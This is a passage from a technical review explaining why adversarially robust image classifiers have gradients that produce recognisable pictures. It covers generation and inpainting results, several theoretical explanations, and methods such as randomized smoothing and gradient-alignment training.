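H(y) is the entropy, or spread, of the labels over the whole set of pictures, and H(y|x) is the average uncertainty about the label of one picture. Santurkar and colleagues generated equal numbers of pictures for every class, so H(y) should be close to its maximum. If it is exactly at the maximum, the score equals 1,000 × exp(−H(y|x)) and depends only on confidence. A score of 259.0 then means that the Inception network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.9 classes, compared with 4.3 classes for BigGAN's score of 233.1.

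A classifier's confidence can rise greatly without any improvement in image quality. Barratt and Sharma altered pictures specifically to raise the Inception Score and reached 900.15 out of a possible 1,000, but the pictures looked no more natural.

High classifier confidence alone does not improve FID, and a picture classified with unusually high confidence can make FID worse if its features are also unusual. GANs also have an advantage on FID, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, because their training, unlike a classifier's, explicitly rewards pictures that a discriminator can't tell from real data.

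On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier did worse than the GANs on the Inception Score too, scoring 7.5 against 9.22 for BigGAN and 8.4 for WGAN-GP, an older GAN. Real training pictures scored 11.2. If adversarial confidence inflates the score elsewhere, the likely reason it doesn't here is that the Inception network uses ImageNet's labels. Barratt and Sharma found that the labels it most often predicts for CIFAR-10 pictures include "moving van", "fox squirrel" and "milk can". Its average uncertainty was 4.66 bits on CIFAR-10 training pictures, compared with 1.97 bits on ImageNet validation photographs. Raising a classifier's confidence in "cat" does not single out one of ImageNet's several breeds of cat, so less of that confidence can carry over to the score.

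### The same objective for other tasks

Changing the starting picture, or adding a penalty, turns the generation procedure into other image tools. Santurkar and colleagues used these settings:

| Task | Starting picture | Steps | Largest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Random seed for the class | 60 of size 1 | 40 |
| Horse to zebra | Photograph | 80 of size 0.5 | 60 |
| Inpainting | Photograph with a 60 by 60 patch in its average colour | 720 of size 0.1 | 21 |
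| Eightfold super-resolution | Small picture enlarged by repeating pixels | 40 of size 1 | 8 |

Inpainting means filling in a missing part of a picture. The objective is

x_I = argmin over x′ of L(x′, y) + λ ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where the mask m is 1 in the missing region. It is the objective for painting features into a photograph, with the loss for a class in place of a single coordinate. The method needs the label y, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture.

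Many of the repaired pictures closely resembled the originals. Santurkar and colleagues divide the failures into those where the new region differs from the original but fits the rest of the picture, and those where it is plainly wrong. The first kind is expected, because the loss depends on the label and not on the missing pixels. If a patch hides a dog's ear, any ear that raises the classifier's score for "dog" will lower the loss.

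Super-resolution adds detail to a small picture. The steps raise the probability of the correct class while keeping the result close to the enlarged original. On the nine animal groups, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard method that fits smooth curves through the known pixels. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is real, but it is only about 5% less squared error. The method also uses the class label, which interpolation doesn't have. The visual difference was larger, with much sharper detail in the parts that matter for the class. The results still looked blocky because the starting enlargement was crude, and Santurkar and colleagues expected a smoother starting picture to help.

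The seed can be a sketch. A graduate student with no training in art drew simple animals, and gradient steps toward the chosen class added realistic texture while keeping the main features of the drawing. These results are a handful of examples, without measurements.

### One label for every pixel

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so moving toward "car" doesn't specify where the car should be. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so gradient steps can move an image toward a full map of labels, with cars in one region and a person in another. In *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) tested whether robust training has the same effect on segmentation networks as on classifiers. He expected the per-pixel labels to produce better images than a classifier does.

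He compared four networks that distinguish 21 kinds of region, including background. One was a standard network. Another combined the early layers of Engstrom and colleagues' robust ImageNet classifier with new final layers, which he trained in the ordinary way. He trained the other two adversarially, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, but he had only enough computing power for nine passes through the data for one and three for the other. The overlap columns show the overlap score used in Network Dissection, here measured between predicted and true regions. Scores are percentages, averaged over the kinds of region.

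| Network | Correct pixels | Correct pixels under attack | Overlap | Overlap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 91.4% | 20.5% | 60.5% | 2.0% |
| Robust early layers only, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 68.4% | 19.0% | 7.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 80.4% | 32.2% | 15.5% |
| Adversarially trained, ResNet-101 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% |

For the first test, he blanked out a region of 100 by 100 pixels and took gradient steps toward the true label map, with a penalty for changes elsewhere. The standard network filled the gap with fine, meaningless patterns. The adversarially trained networks mostly produced plausible colours and shapes. One of them completed the body of an airliner and added a rudder. The other, whose overlap score was only 6.8%, added what looked like windows to the same picture. As with the 45% accurate classifier, a network can be poor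 at its own task and still have gradients that produce recognisable parts.

The network with robust early layers did better than the standard one but could not fill the gaps convincingly. This suggests that meaningful coordinates are not enough, and that the final layers must also combine them in a way that survives an attack. However, this network was trained on a different dataset from the others, so its final layers may have been worse for reasons unrelated to robustness.

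Whether the networks succeeded depended on the part of the image. One adversarially trained network drew a good right headlight on a car but failed on the left one, and the other drew nothing resembling a headlight on either side. Both failed to restore a cyclist's face, although they matched his skin colour when they filled in his legs.

In the second test, Sandoval-Segura started from a plain picture in the average colour of the original and let the steps change every pixel. One adversarially trained network filled the car region with what he calls "quasi-cars", with windows and wheels, and put legs and part of an arm where the person belonged. The other produced a more abstract picture, with some faces in the person's region and many shapes like tail lights in the cars' region. The parts were in the right regions but did not form whole objects. The loss adds up a separate error for each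 pixel, so a region full of wheels and windows can have a low loss without containing a complete car.

Contrary to his expectation, these pictures were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues had made with classifiers. He suggests that training a network with a single label for the whole picture may teach it about whole objects and give less noisy gradients. But he had also cut the training short, which could explain the difference too, and his experiments can't separate the two explanations.

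## Why do robust classifiers behave this way?

Gradient steps along a direction v add the pixel pattern J(x)ᵀv to an image. The question is why this pattern looks like noise without adversarial training but becomes recognisable with it.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, based on the features that survive an attack, the geometry of photographs, an energy computed from the class scores, and the way features share units. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true.

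### Strong and weak features

Tsipras and colleagues illustrated their explanation with a model small enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 101 numbers in place of pixels. The first number is a strong feature that equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 100 are weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

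One weak feature predicts the label with only 61.8% accuracy. Averaging all 100 leaves the mean at 0.3y but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the average has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak feature by 0.6 against the label moves its mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%, even though the shift is smaller than the ordinary variation of any single weak feature. The same shift reduces a strong feature of 1 to 0.4 without changing its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still 95% accurate.

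| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gradient of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | (0, 0.01, 0.01, …, 0.01) |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | (1, 0, 0, …, 0) |

The last column shows how this example relates to images. Following the averaging classifier's gradient changes 100 numbers slightly, while following the other classifier's gradient changes only the strong feature. The first case resembles a standard network, where gradient steps spread faint noise over a photograph.

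No classifier can combine the best results from both rows. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this data, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under the attack. One that matches the averaging classifier's 99.87% is therefore limited to about 2.6% under attack. They also proved that ordinary training gives a standard kind of linear classifier over 99% accuracy without the attack and under 1% with it, while adversarial training gives it 95% in both cases. That proof requires the weak features to be slightly stronger than those above, with a mean of at least 0.4y when there are 100 of them.

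Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed the same pattern in real data. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, so in this simple case the choice of features accounts for the robustness.

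However, the toy result depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 instead, an attacker who targets only the strong feature can reverse its sign every time. An attacker who spreads the budget evenly over the 100 weak features shifts each by only 0.11, and averaging them still gives 97.1% accuracy. The weak features are therefore the robust ones under this budget. Most of the pictures came from networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, so the toy model explains those pictures only if recognisable features, such as stripes, are also large in the ℓ2 norm. This is plausible because stripes change many pixels by a lot, but it is an assumption of the toy model.

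Tsipras and colleagues argue that people recognise the surviving features because the changes allowed to the attacker include ones that people ignore. A network that is also insensitive to them shares one property of human vision, and in this sense the set of allowed changes encodes a prior about perception. As evidence, they showed that the loss gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features, even though the gradients were only scaled and clipped. They described these experiments as exploratory.

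The argument explains why a robust network stops using patterns too faint to see, but not why it uses some visible patterns rather than others. For example, it doesn't rule out a robust classifier that associates "horse" with blue sky.

### Gradients along the surface of photographs

Most lists of 150,528 pixel values look like static when displayed as pictures. Researchers commonly assume that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Under this assumption, a small on-manifold change to a photograph, such as turning a person's head slightly, produces another plausible photograph. Off-manifold changes are perpendicular to the surface and lead away from plausible photographs.

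Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, used this picture to explain perceptually aligned gradients, which are input gradients that highlight or add things people recognise. Their central quantity compares how much a model's output f changes under the off-manifold part of some random noise u with how much it changes under all of it:

ρ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

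A model is off-manifold robust if ρ is small. The gradient g of f also has an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, as the noise becomes very small,

ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

Small noise u changes the output by about g · u, where g is the output's gradient. If u has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖² for the whole noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for its off-manifold part. The ratio of the second to the first is ρ = ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖². If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it, ρ is 16/25, or 0.64. If training cuts the perpendicular part to 1, ρ falls to 0.1 and the gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

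This theorem holds for any smooth function, including a single coordinate of a standard network. It is not about training or people, so connecting it to the pictures requires two further claims, both of which Srinivas and colleagues label as hypotheses.

Their first hypothesis is that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on what they call the signal manifold. They divide a picture into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which is independent of the label. When a classifier tells cats from dogs, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor, provided both animals appear in the same kinds of places. They proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, lie on the signal manifold, since changing the distractor can't change its answer.

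The second hypothesis is that robust networks are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold. This is surprising, because robust training has no information about any manifold and penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the combination with the classification loss makes the difference. If training adds a penalty λ‖g‖² on the size of the gradient, then

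λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

Shrinking g_on raises the classification loss because it makes photographs harder to tell apart, whereas shrinking g_off does not raise the loss, since the training photographs do not vary in those directions. The off-manifold part, g_off, should therefore disappear first.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s trained to many levels of robustness, using adversarial training and other methods. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, supplied an estimate of the manifold. To measure perceptual alignment, they used LPIPS to compare each network's gradient with the gradient of log p(x|y), the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of its class. A separate diffusion model, a modern kind of image generator, estimated that second gradient. They found three regimes:

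| Regime | Sensitivity to off-manifold noise | Sensitivity to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Likeness to the generator's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, then rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still good | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Declining |

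The argument about the penalty predicts this order of events, which was similar across training methods. On ImageNet, the likeness increased with robustness across the available networks. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, Srinivas and colleagues trained even more robust networks and again saw the likeness decline. A best level of robustness may also explain why a decoder trained by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues did best, by some measures, on the features of a moderately robust network.

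Another experiment added a letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits, so that the digit was the signal and the letter was a distractor. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the robust network.

The evidence for off-manifold robustness is good, but the evidence linking it to the signal manifold is weaker. The diffusion model's gradient describes the whole picture, including the background, so matching it cannot show that a network ignores the distractor. Only the experiment on digits with the letter "A" tests this. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many varied classes, the distinction between signal and distractor may disappear, because backgrounds carry information about the label. For example, a bird feeder is part of the signal for "hummingbird" if feeders occur mostly in photographs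 of hummingbirds.

Srinivas and colleagues also say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their account covers only a single gradient at a photograph, but a walk from a random seed begins far from the manifold, where the theorem does not apply.

### An energy computed from the class scores

Another explanation starts with the overall level of a classifier's scores, which ordinary training does not constrain. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) uses this overall level to rate how likely the picture itself is.

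An energy E(x) defines a probability density for pictures through

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Low energy means high density. Grathwohl and colleagues set the joint energy of a picture x and a class y to minus the class score:

E(x, y) = −s_y(x)

Adding up exp(−E(x, y)) over all the classes gives the density of the picture alone, up to the constant, and therefore its marginal energy:

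E(x) = −log Σ_k exp( s_k(x) )

Dividing the joint density by the marginal density cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probability, so the classifier is unchanged. The extra information is in the overall level of its scores.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives one picture the scores 2 and 0, and another the scores 12 and 10. Softmax gives both pictures 88.1% for the first class. But their energies are −2.13 and −12.13, so the second picture has about 22,000 times the density of the first. Ordinary training doesn't make this comparison meaningful, because the classification loss is the same for both pictures.

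In these terms, the loss for a correct label y is

L = E(x, y) − E(x)

Zhu and colleagues used this identity to describe adversarial training. The attack searches for a nearby picture with a high loss, which in practice has a high joint energy. The weight update then lowers that picture's energy. Repeating this around each training photograph should leave a broad, flat region of low energy. Gradient steps toward a class lower the same joint energy, so they should lead toward these regions.

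Dedicated energy-based models learn a similarly shaped energy function by the opposite method. Their training generates pictures that have low energy under the current model, and raises their energy while lowering that of real photographs.

Zhu and colleagues tracked the energies over 50 training passes through CIFAR-10. As they expected, attacks raised the joint energy throughout training and weight updates lowered it again. The effect of the updates on the marginal energy E(x) fluctuated around zero. They also mapped the joint energy around one photograph along two random directions. With the standard classifier, the photograph was on a steep slope at high energy. With the robust classifier, the energy around the photograph was lower and flatter, although the lowest point was still some distance away.

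One photograph and two directions are thin evidence. They also measured how well the energy's gradients match those of the real data, using the average of

½‖∇E‖² − (sum of the second derivatives of E)

over the data, where lower is better. For the joint energy, the standard classifier scored 6.97 and the robust one 2.83. But an energy that is the same for every picture has no slope and no curvature, so it scores 0. By this measure the robust classifier's gradients are closer to the data's than the standard one's, yet further away than having no gradient at all. The figures support the claim that adversarial training flattens the energy, but not that the remaining slope points toward real pictures. The score for the marginal energy also fell, from 23.08 to 3.12, so adversarial training evidently flattens E(x) too, even though its updates don't consistently lower it.

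Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, examined the marginal energy more widely. When they attacked standard networks without aiming at a particular wrong label, the energy of the pictures fell steeply with every PGD step and ended well below that of the original photographs. Attacks aimed at a chosen label raised the energy.

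The loss identity makes the first result less surprising. One way to raise E(x, y) − E(x) is to lower E(x), and raising the scores of wrong classes does that. Still, the result means that a standard network gives its lowest energies to pictures that look like slightly noisy photographs. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* contrasts this finding with the common assumption that adversarial pictures leave the data manifold. Both can be true if the network's density is wrong, since a picture can then be implausible as a photograph but very likely under the network's density.

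Adversarial training narrows the gap between the energies of a photograph and its attacked copy. Mirza and colleagues found that the gap was smaller in more robust networks and that all of the best models on RobustBench had a smooth marginal energy. They also found that the gap widened sharply during robust overfitting, when accuracy under attack on new pictures starts to decline late in training.

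In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) studied the sudden collapse of robustness that can occur when training uses one-step attacks. The energy gap jumped when the collapse began. Adding a penalty on the gap to the training loss reduced both the sudden collapse and the slower overfitting. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the energy gap deliberately.

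However, that experiment connects smooth energy with robustness, not with recognisable pictures. The most direct support for a link with pictures is that training the energy itself, by adding a generative loss, improves the samples. The theory also doesn't cover single coordinates, because both energies depend on the representation only through the class scores, and very different sets of coordinates could produce the same scores.

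### Removing small mixtures from each feature

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a possible explanation for why individual coordinates become readable. It proposes that ordinary training already finds good features but mixes a little of everything else into each one, and that adversarial training removes what was mixed in.

They proved this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. Each input is a sum of a few patterns from a fixed list,

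x = Σ_j z_j M_j + noise

where the M_j are d mutually perpendicular patterns and only about k of the numbers z_j differ from zero. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the z_j. After ordinary training, many hidden neurons have weights of roughly the form

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{i≠j} M_i

This omits constant factors and assumes that all patterns contribute equally to the label. The first term is a pure feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture. A single neuron therefore mixes robust and non-robust parts.

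The mixture is harmless on ordinary inputs but dangerous under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns and each input contains 25 of them at a strength of +0.2 or −0.2, so that the input has length 1. The mixture then contains 0.0025 of every pattern. On an ordinary input, the mixture's 25 small contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.0025, which is negligible beside the 0.2 from the neuron's own pattern.

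An attacker can instead add 0.002 of each of the 10,000 patterns. This change has a length of 0.2, but its effects on the mixture all have the same sign and add up to 0.05. With 25 active neurons, the score moves by 1.25. A typical input has a score of about 1 or less, so the attack usually reverses the label. If the neurons were pure, the same change would move the score by 0.05.

The mixture arises because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns correlates with it slightly. The mixture hardly affects the network's output on ordinary inputs, so training on them doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network is almost perfectly accurate and almost entirely non-robust, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training then makes it robust while changing only a vanishing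 share of the weights. Every network trained on the same data learns much the same mixture, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

In the same example, the gradient of the score is the sum of the weights of the active neurons. The 25 pure patterns are perpendicular to each other, and their sum has length 5. The mixtures all point the same way, and their sum has length 6.25, so they dominate the gradient. Purification leaves only the patterns present in the input, which would turn a noisy gradient for a class into a recognisable one.

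This explanation works less well for a single neuron. The mixture there has length 0.25, compared with 1 for the pure pattern, so raising the neuron's activation should produce a mostly clean picture even before adversarial training. Standard networks don't behave this way at their last feature layer. Each coordinate in that layer depends on many units in earlier layers, and their mixtures might add up as they do for the class score, but the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer.

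Experiments on CIFAR-10 give the idea some support in deeper networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 normally, then adversarially. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy on unmodified images from over 80% to over 65%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%. Most neurons' weights stayed close to their values from normal training, while the weights of different neurons had little in common. In visualizations of deep layers, a car surrounded by other patterns became a cleaner car after adversarial training. The perturbations used to attack the robust network also looked more like parts of real pictures.

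The weights are similar partly because the experiment started adversarial training from the ordinary weights. Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li explain that they couldn't match up the neurons of two networks trained that way. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the mixtures from the beginning instead of removing them.

### More features than coordinates

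A more recent explanation for the mixing is superposition. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap. This works well when few features are active at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

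Features interfere when their directions overlap, so activating one changes the measured strength of the others. Suppose the direction for "stripes" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If an ordinary picture activates two of these at a strength of 0.05, the measured strength of stripes rises by 0.01, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores such small values. An attacker who activates all 50 at the same strength raises the measured strength of stripes by 0.25. The resulting change to the picture looks like noise because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with stripes.

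Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They knew the true features, so they could measure superposition directly. They could also control it, because the network represents more features when each is active less often. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

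They then ran the experiment in reverse by training the small networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these robust networks represented fewer features per dimension than non-robust ones. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well.

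In real networks nobody knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly. They took ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and reconstructed their activations with a fixed number of active directions. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and write that they can't think of another explanation.

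An autoencoder could also reconstruct a robust network's activations more easily because they vary in fewer ways, whether or not the features overlap. Robust networks do discard information, since their accuracy is lower, and Chen and colleagues found that units in these networks respond to simpler things.

A second measurement fits the theory better. An attack that works through interference should make a picture activate more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, an ordinary picture activated about 126 directions, and a picture attacked with PGD activated about 351. However, a picture attacked with a weaker one-step method activated only 128.

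Superposition is the most direct explanation for why single units become readable. If 100 features share 20 units, most units must respond to several features. Increasing one unit's activation then adds parts of many features to the image, and the result looks like noise. If adversarial training reduces the number of features, some units can respond to only one.

But having enough units for every feature does not by itself give each feature its own unit. Twenty features in 20 units can still lie along 20 perpendicular directions that each combine many units. The small networks can't show whether features align with single units, because any rotation of their 20 hidden units gives exactly the same outputs once the weights are adjusted to match. Real networks apply a nonlinear operation to each unit separately, which may favour single units, but Gorton and Lewis did not test this. The concept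 counts by Chen and colleagues are only mild evidence for such alignment, since robust units were slightly more selective than standard ones but still far from one concept each.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All four explanations imply that a standard network's gradient has a large component that people can't interpret, and that adversarial training shrinks this component. They differ on whether the component is useful.

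In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features help predict the label, so a robust classifier has to give up useful information, and its accuracy falls from 99.87% to 95%. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the component that adversarial training removes as a by-product of gradient descent. They write that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones, and in their theory the network stays almost perfectly accurate. Gorton and Lewis attribute the component to interference between useful features. In their account, robust training lowers accuracy because the network can represent fewer of these features.

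Real robust networks lose accuracy, which the theorems about purification don't explain. The other two explanations do, but they differ on whether a larger network would help. It can't recover the information in the weak features if nothing else in the picture provides it, but it should help if the problem is that the network lacks capacity. The high accuracy of the very large robust network trained by Wang and colleagues seems to support the second explanation, but that network was also trained on far more images, which may account for the improvement.

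Ilyas and colleagues attacked training pictures so that a network gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on these pictures with the wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary pictures with substantial accuracy, so the attack patterns must carry information about the classes. Weak features that predict the label would explain this. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference would explain it too, because attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. The result does not rule out purification either, because a dense mixture also points in a direction that agrees with the label.

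The two theories of mixing conflict more sharply over its cause. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their data no more patterns than dimensions, made the patterns perpendicular, and used more neurons than patterns. Mixtures formed anyway, so mixing doesn't require a shortage of room. Gorton and Lewis showed in their small networks that crowding increases vulnerability. Both causes may operate in a real network. Separating them would require changing only the amount of superposition in a real network, and Gorton and Lewis write that they have no method for this. Adding units might not work, because the network could use them to represent more features.

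All of these explanations concern small changes to an image, but the walks that generate class images go far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. The theorem about off-manifold robustness applies to vanishingly small noise, the energy measurements compare photographs with nearby attacked copies, and the theories of mixing deal with small perturbations. A gradient that is meaningful near a photograph could turn into noise long before the end of such a walk, and no result described here explains why it so often stays meaningful.

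## Can the same be had without adversarial training?

If adversarial training works by removing an uninterpretable part of the gradient, other ways of removing it should produce recognisable images too. One can average the gradient over noisy copies of a picture, train the gradient directly, or keep a standard network as it is and change how its gradient is used to alter the picture.

### Smoothing with random noise

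Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing. This defence replaces a classifier's output f(x) with its average over noisy copies of the picture:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the two likeliest classes have average probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below

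(σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed distance is 0.73.

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with random noise added, but without adversarial attacks. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, roughly 65 times the usual limit of 3.0 for adversarial perturbations, but it isn't chosen to cause errors.

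To move a picture toward class c, Kaur and colleagues raised the average score of c over noisy copies of the picture. The gradient of this average is the average of J(x + ε)ᵀw_c, so the class direction w_c stays the same and only the pixel pattern changes. They estimated this gradient from 20 copies per step. Averaging shrinks any part of the gradient that varies independently from copy to copy by a factor of about √20, or 4.5, while any part common to all copies keeps its size.

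They took 300 steps of size 0.7 and kept the image within a distance of 40 of the starting image. Under the same limit, a standard network produced grainy images without coherent features of the target class, while the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced images that resembled the class. The smoothed network also generated recognisable images from random seeds, though they often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. More noise improved coherence. At σ = 1.0 the images tended to show one instance of the class, whereas at σ = 0.25 its features were scattered across the image.

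Kaur and colleagues concluded that their result supports the hypothesis that perceptually aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers, but said the cause remained unclear. Their caution is appropriate because two kinds of robust classifier are a small sample and they judged the pictures by eye. But the result does show that these gradients don't require the min-max training objective.

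The standard network had neither noise in training nor averaging during the walk, so it is less clear which of the two made the difference. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) averaged over noise with a standard CLIP model, without retraining it, and its gradients matched the prompts only somewhat better. This suggests that training on noise matters too. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason by deriving a gradient-alignment objective from the loss on noisy pictures.

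Kaur and colleagues also smoothed a network that others had trained adversarially, and saw no large difference in the images even though its robustness guarantees were much better. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, 2020) also reports aligned gradients in networks that were not highly robust because they were trained against only small perturbations.

### Training the gradients directly

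If robust training produces aligned gradients, do aligned gradients produce robustness? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary classification loss:

L(θ; x, y) + λ Σ_k [ 1 − cos( ∇s_k(x), g(x, k) ) ]

Here ∇s_k(x) is the gradient of class k's score with respect to the picture, and g(x, k) is a target for that gradient. The cosine compares only directions, so the term doesn't penalise large gradients. Training used only unmodified pictures.

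Nobody knows the right gradient for a picture, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest were differences r − x, which point from the picture x to a picture r that represents class k. For r they used one arbitrary training picture of the class, the average of all its pictures, or the member of the class closest to x. The most elaborate target came from a diffusion model, which estimates in what direction a noisy picture x_t becomes more likely. Bayes' rule gives

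∇ log p(k | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | k) − ∇ log p(x_t)

so subtracting the model's general estimate from its estimate for class k leaves a direction that makes the class more probable.

After training, they checked by eye that large steps toward a class added features of that class, then attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unmodified | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
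|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients toward one picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients toward the nearest picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

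With the diffusion model's targets, raising λ from 0 to 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 increased accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 0% to 22.53%, 48.34% and 55.39%, and the class images became clearer. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, the method reached 65.96% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

Ganz and colleagues describe the connection as bidirectional. Their experiment is good evidence of causation because they changed the gradients deliberately, and stronger changes had stronger effects. But it does not show that the network is protected because its gradients are meaningful to people. Suppose each class has one fixed picture r, and the gradient of the class's score points toward r from everywhere. The score then depends only on the distance to r, and if the scores of all classes fall with distance in the same way, the network picks the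 class whose r is nearest. Moving a picture by 0.5 changes its distance to any r by at most 0.5, so a small attack succeeds only when two classes are almost tied for nearest. This robustness comes from the distances and would exist even if every r were a meaningless pattern.

The class average, which is usually a blur, also worked about as well as a real picture. A more cautious reading is that robustness and recognisable gradients share a cause, the loss of the noisy part of the gradient. This would fit the off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues. Aligned gradients also do not guarantee much robustness. When Ganz and colleagues used the three simple targets with a different architecture, a vision transformer, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was only 14% to 15%.

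### Drawing with an unmodified network

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed neither the network nor its training. They used standard CLIP models, in which the vector u for a caption can play the part of a class direction. The aim is to find a picture whose representation points the same way as u, by raising

cos( R(x), u )

Changing the pixels directly produces noise. So Fort and Whitaker write the picture as a sum of layers P_r of increasing size, from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels:

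x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) )

The 1×1 layer sets one colour for the whole picture, a 2×2 layer sets four broad regions, and the 224×224 layer can change every pixel. The method enlarges all layers to full size and adds them up, and the tanh function keeps the result between black and white. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Make 32 copies of the picture, shift each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
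2. Pass the copies through three CLIP models and compute how the similarity to the caption changes with every entry of every layer.
3. Average these gradients and update all the layers together.

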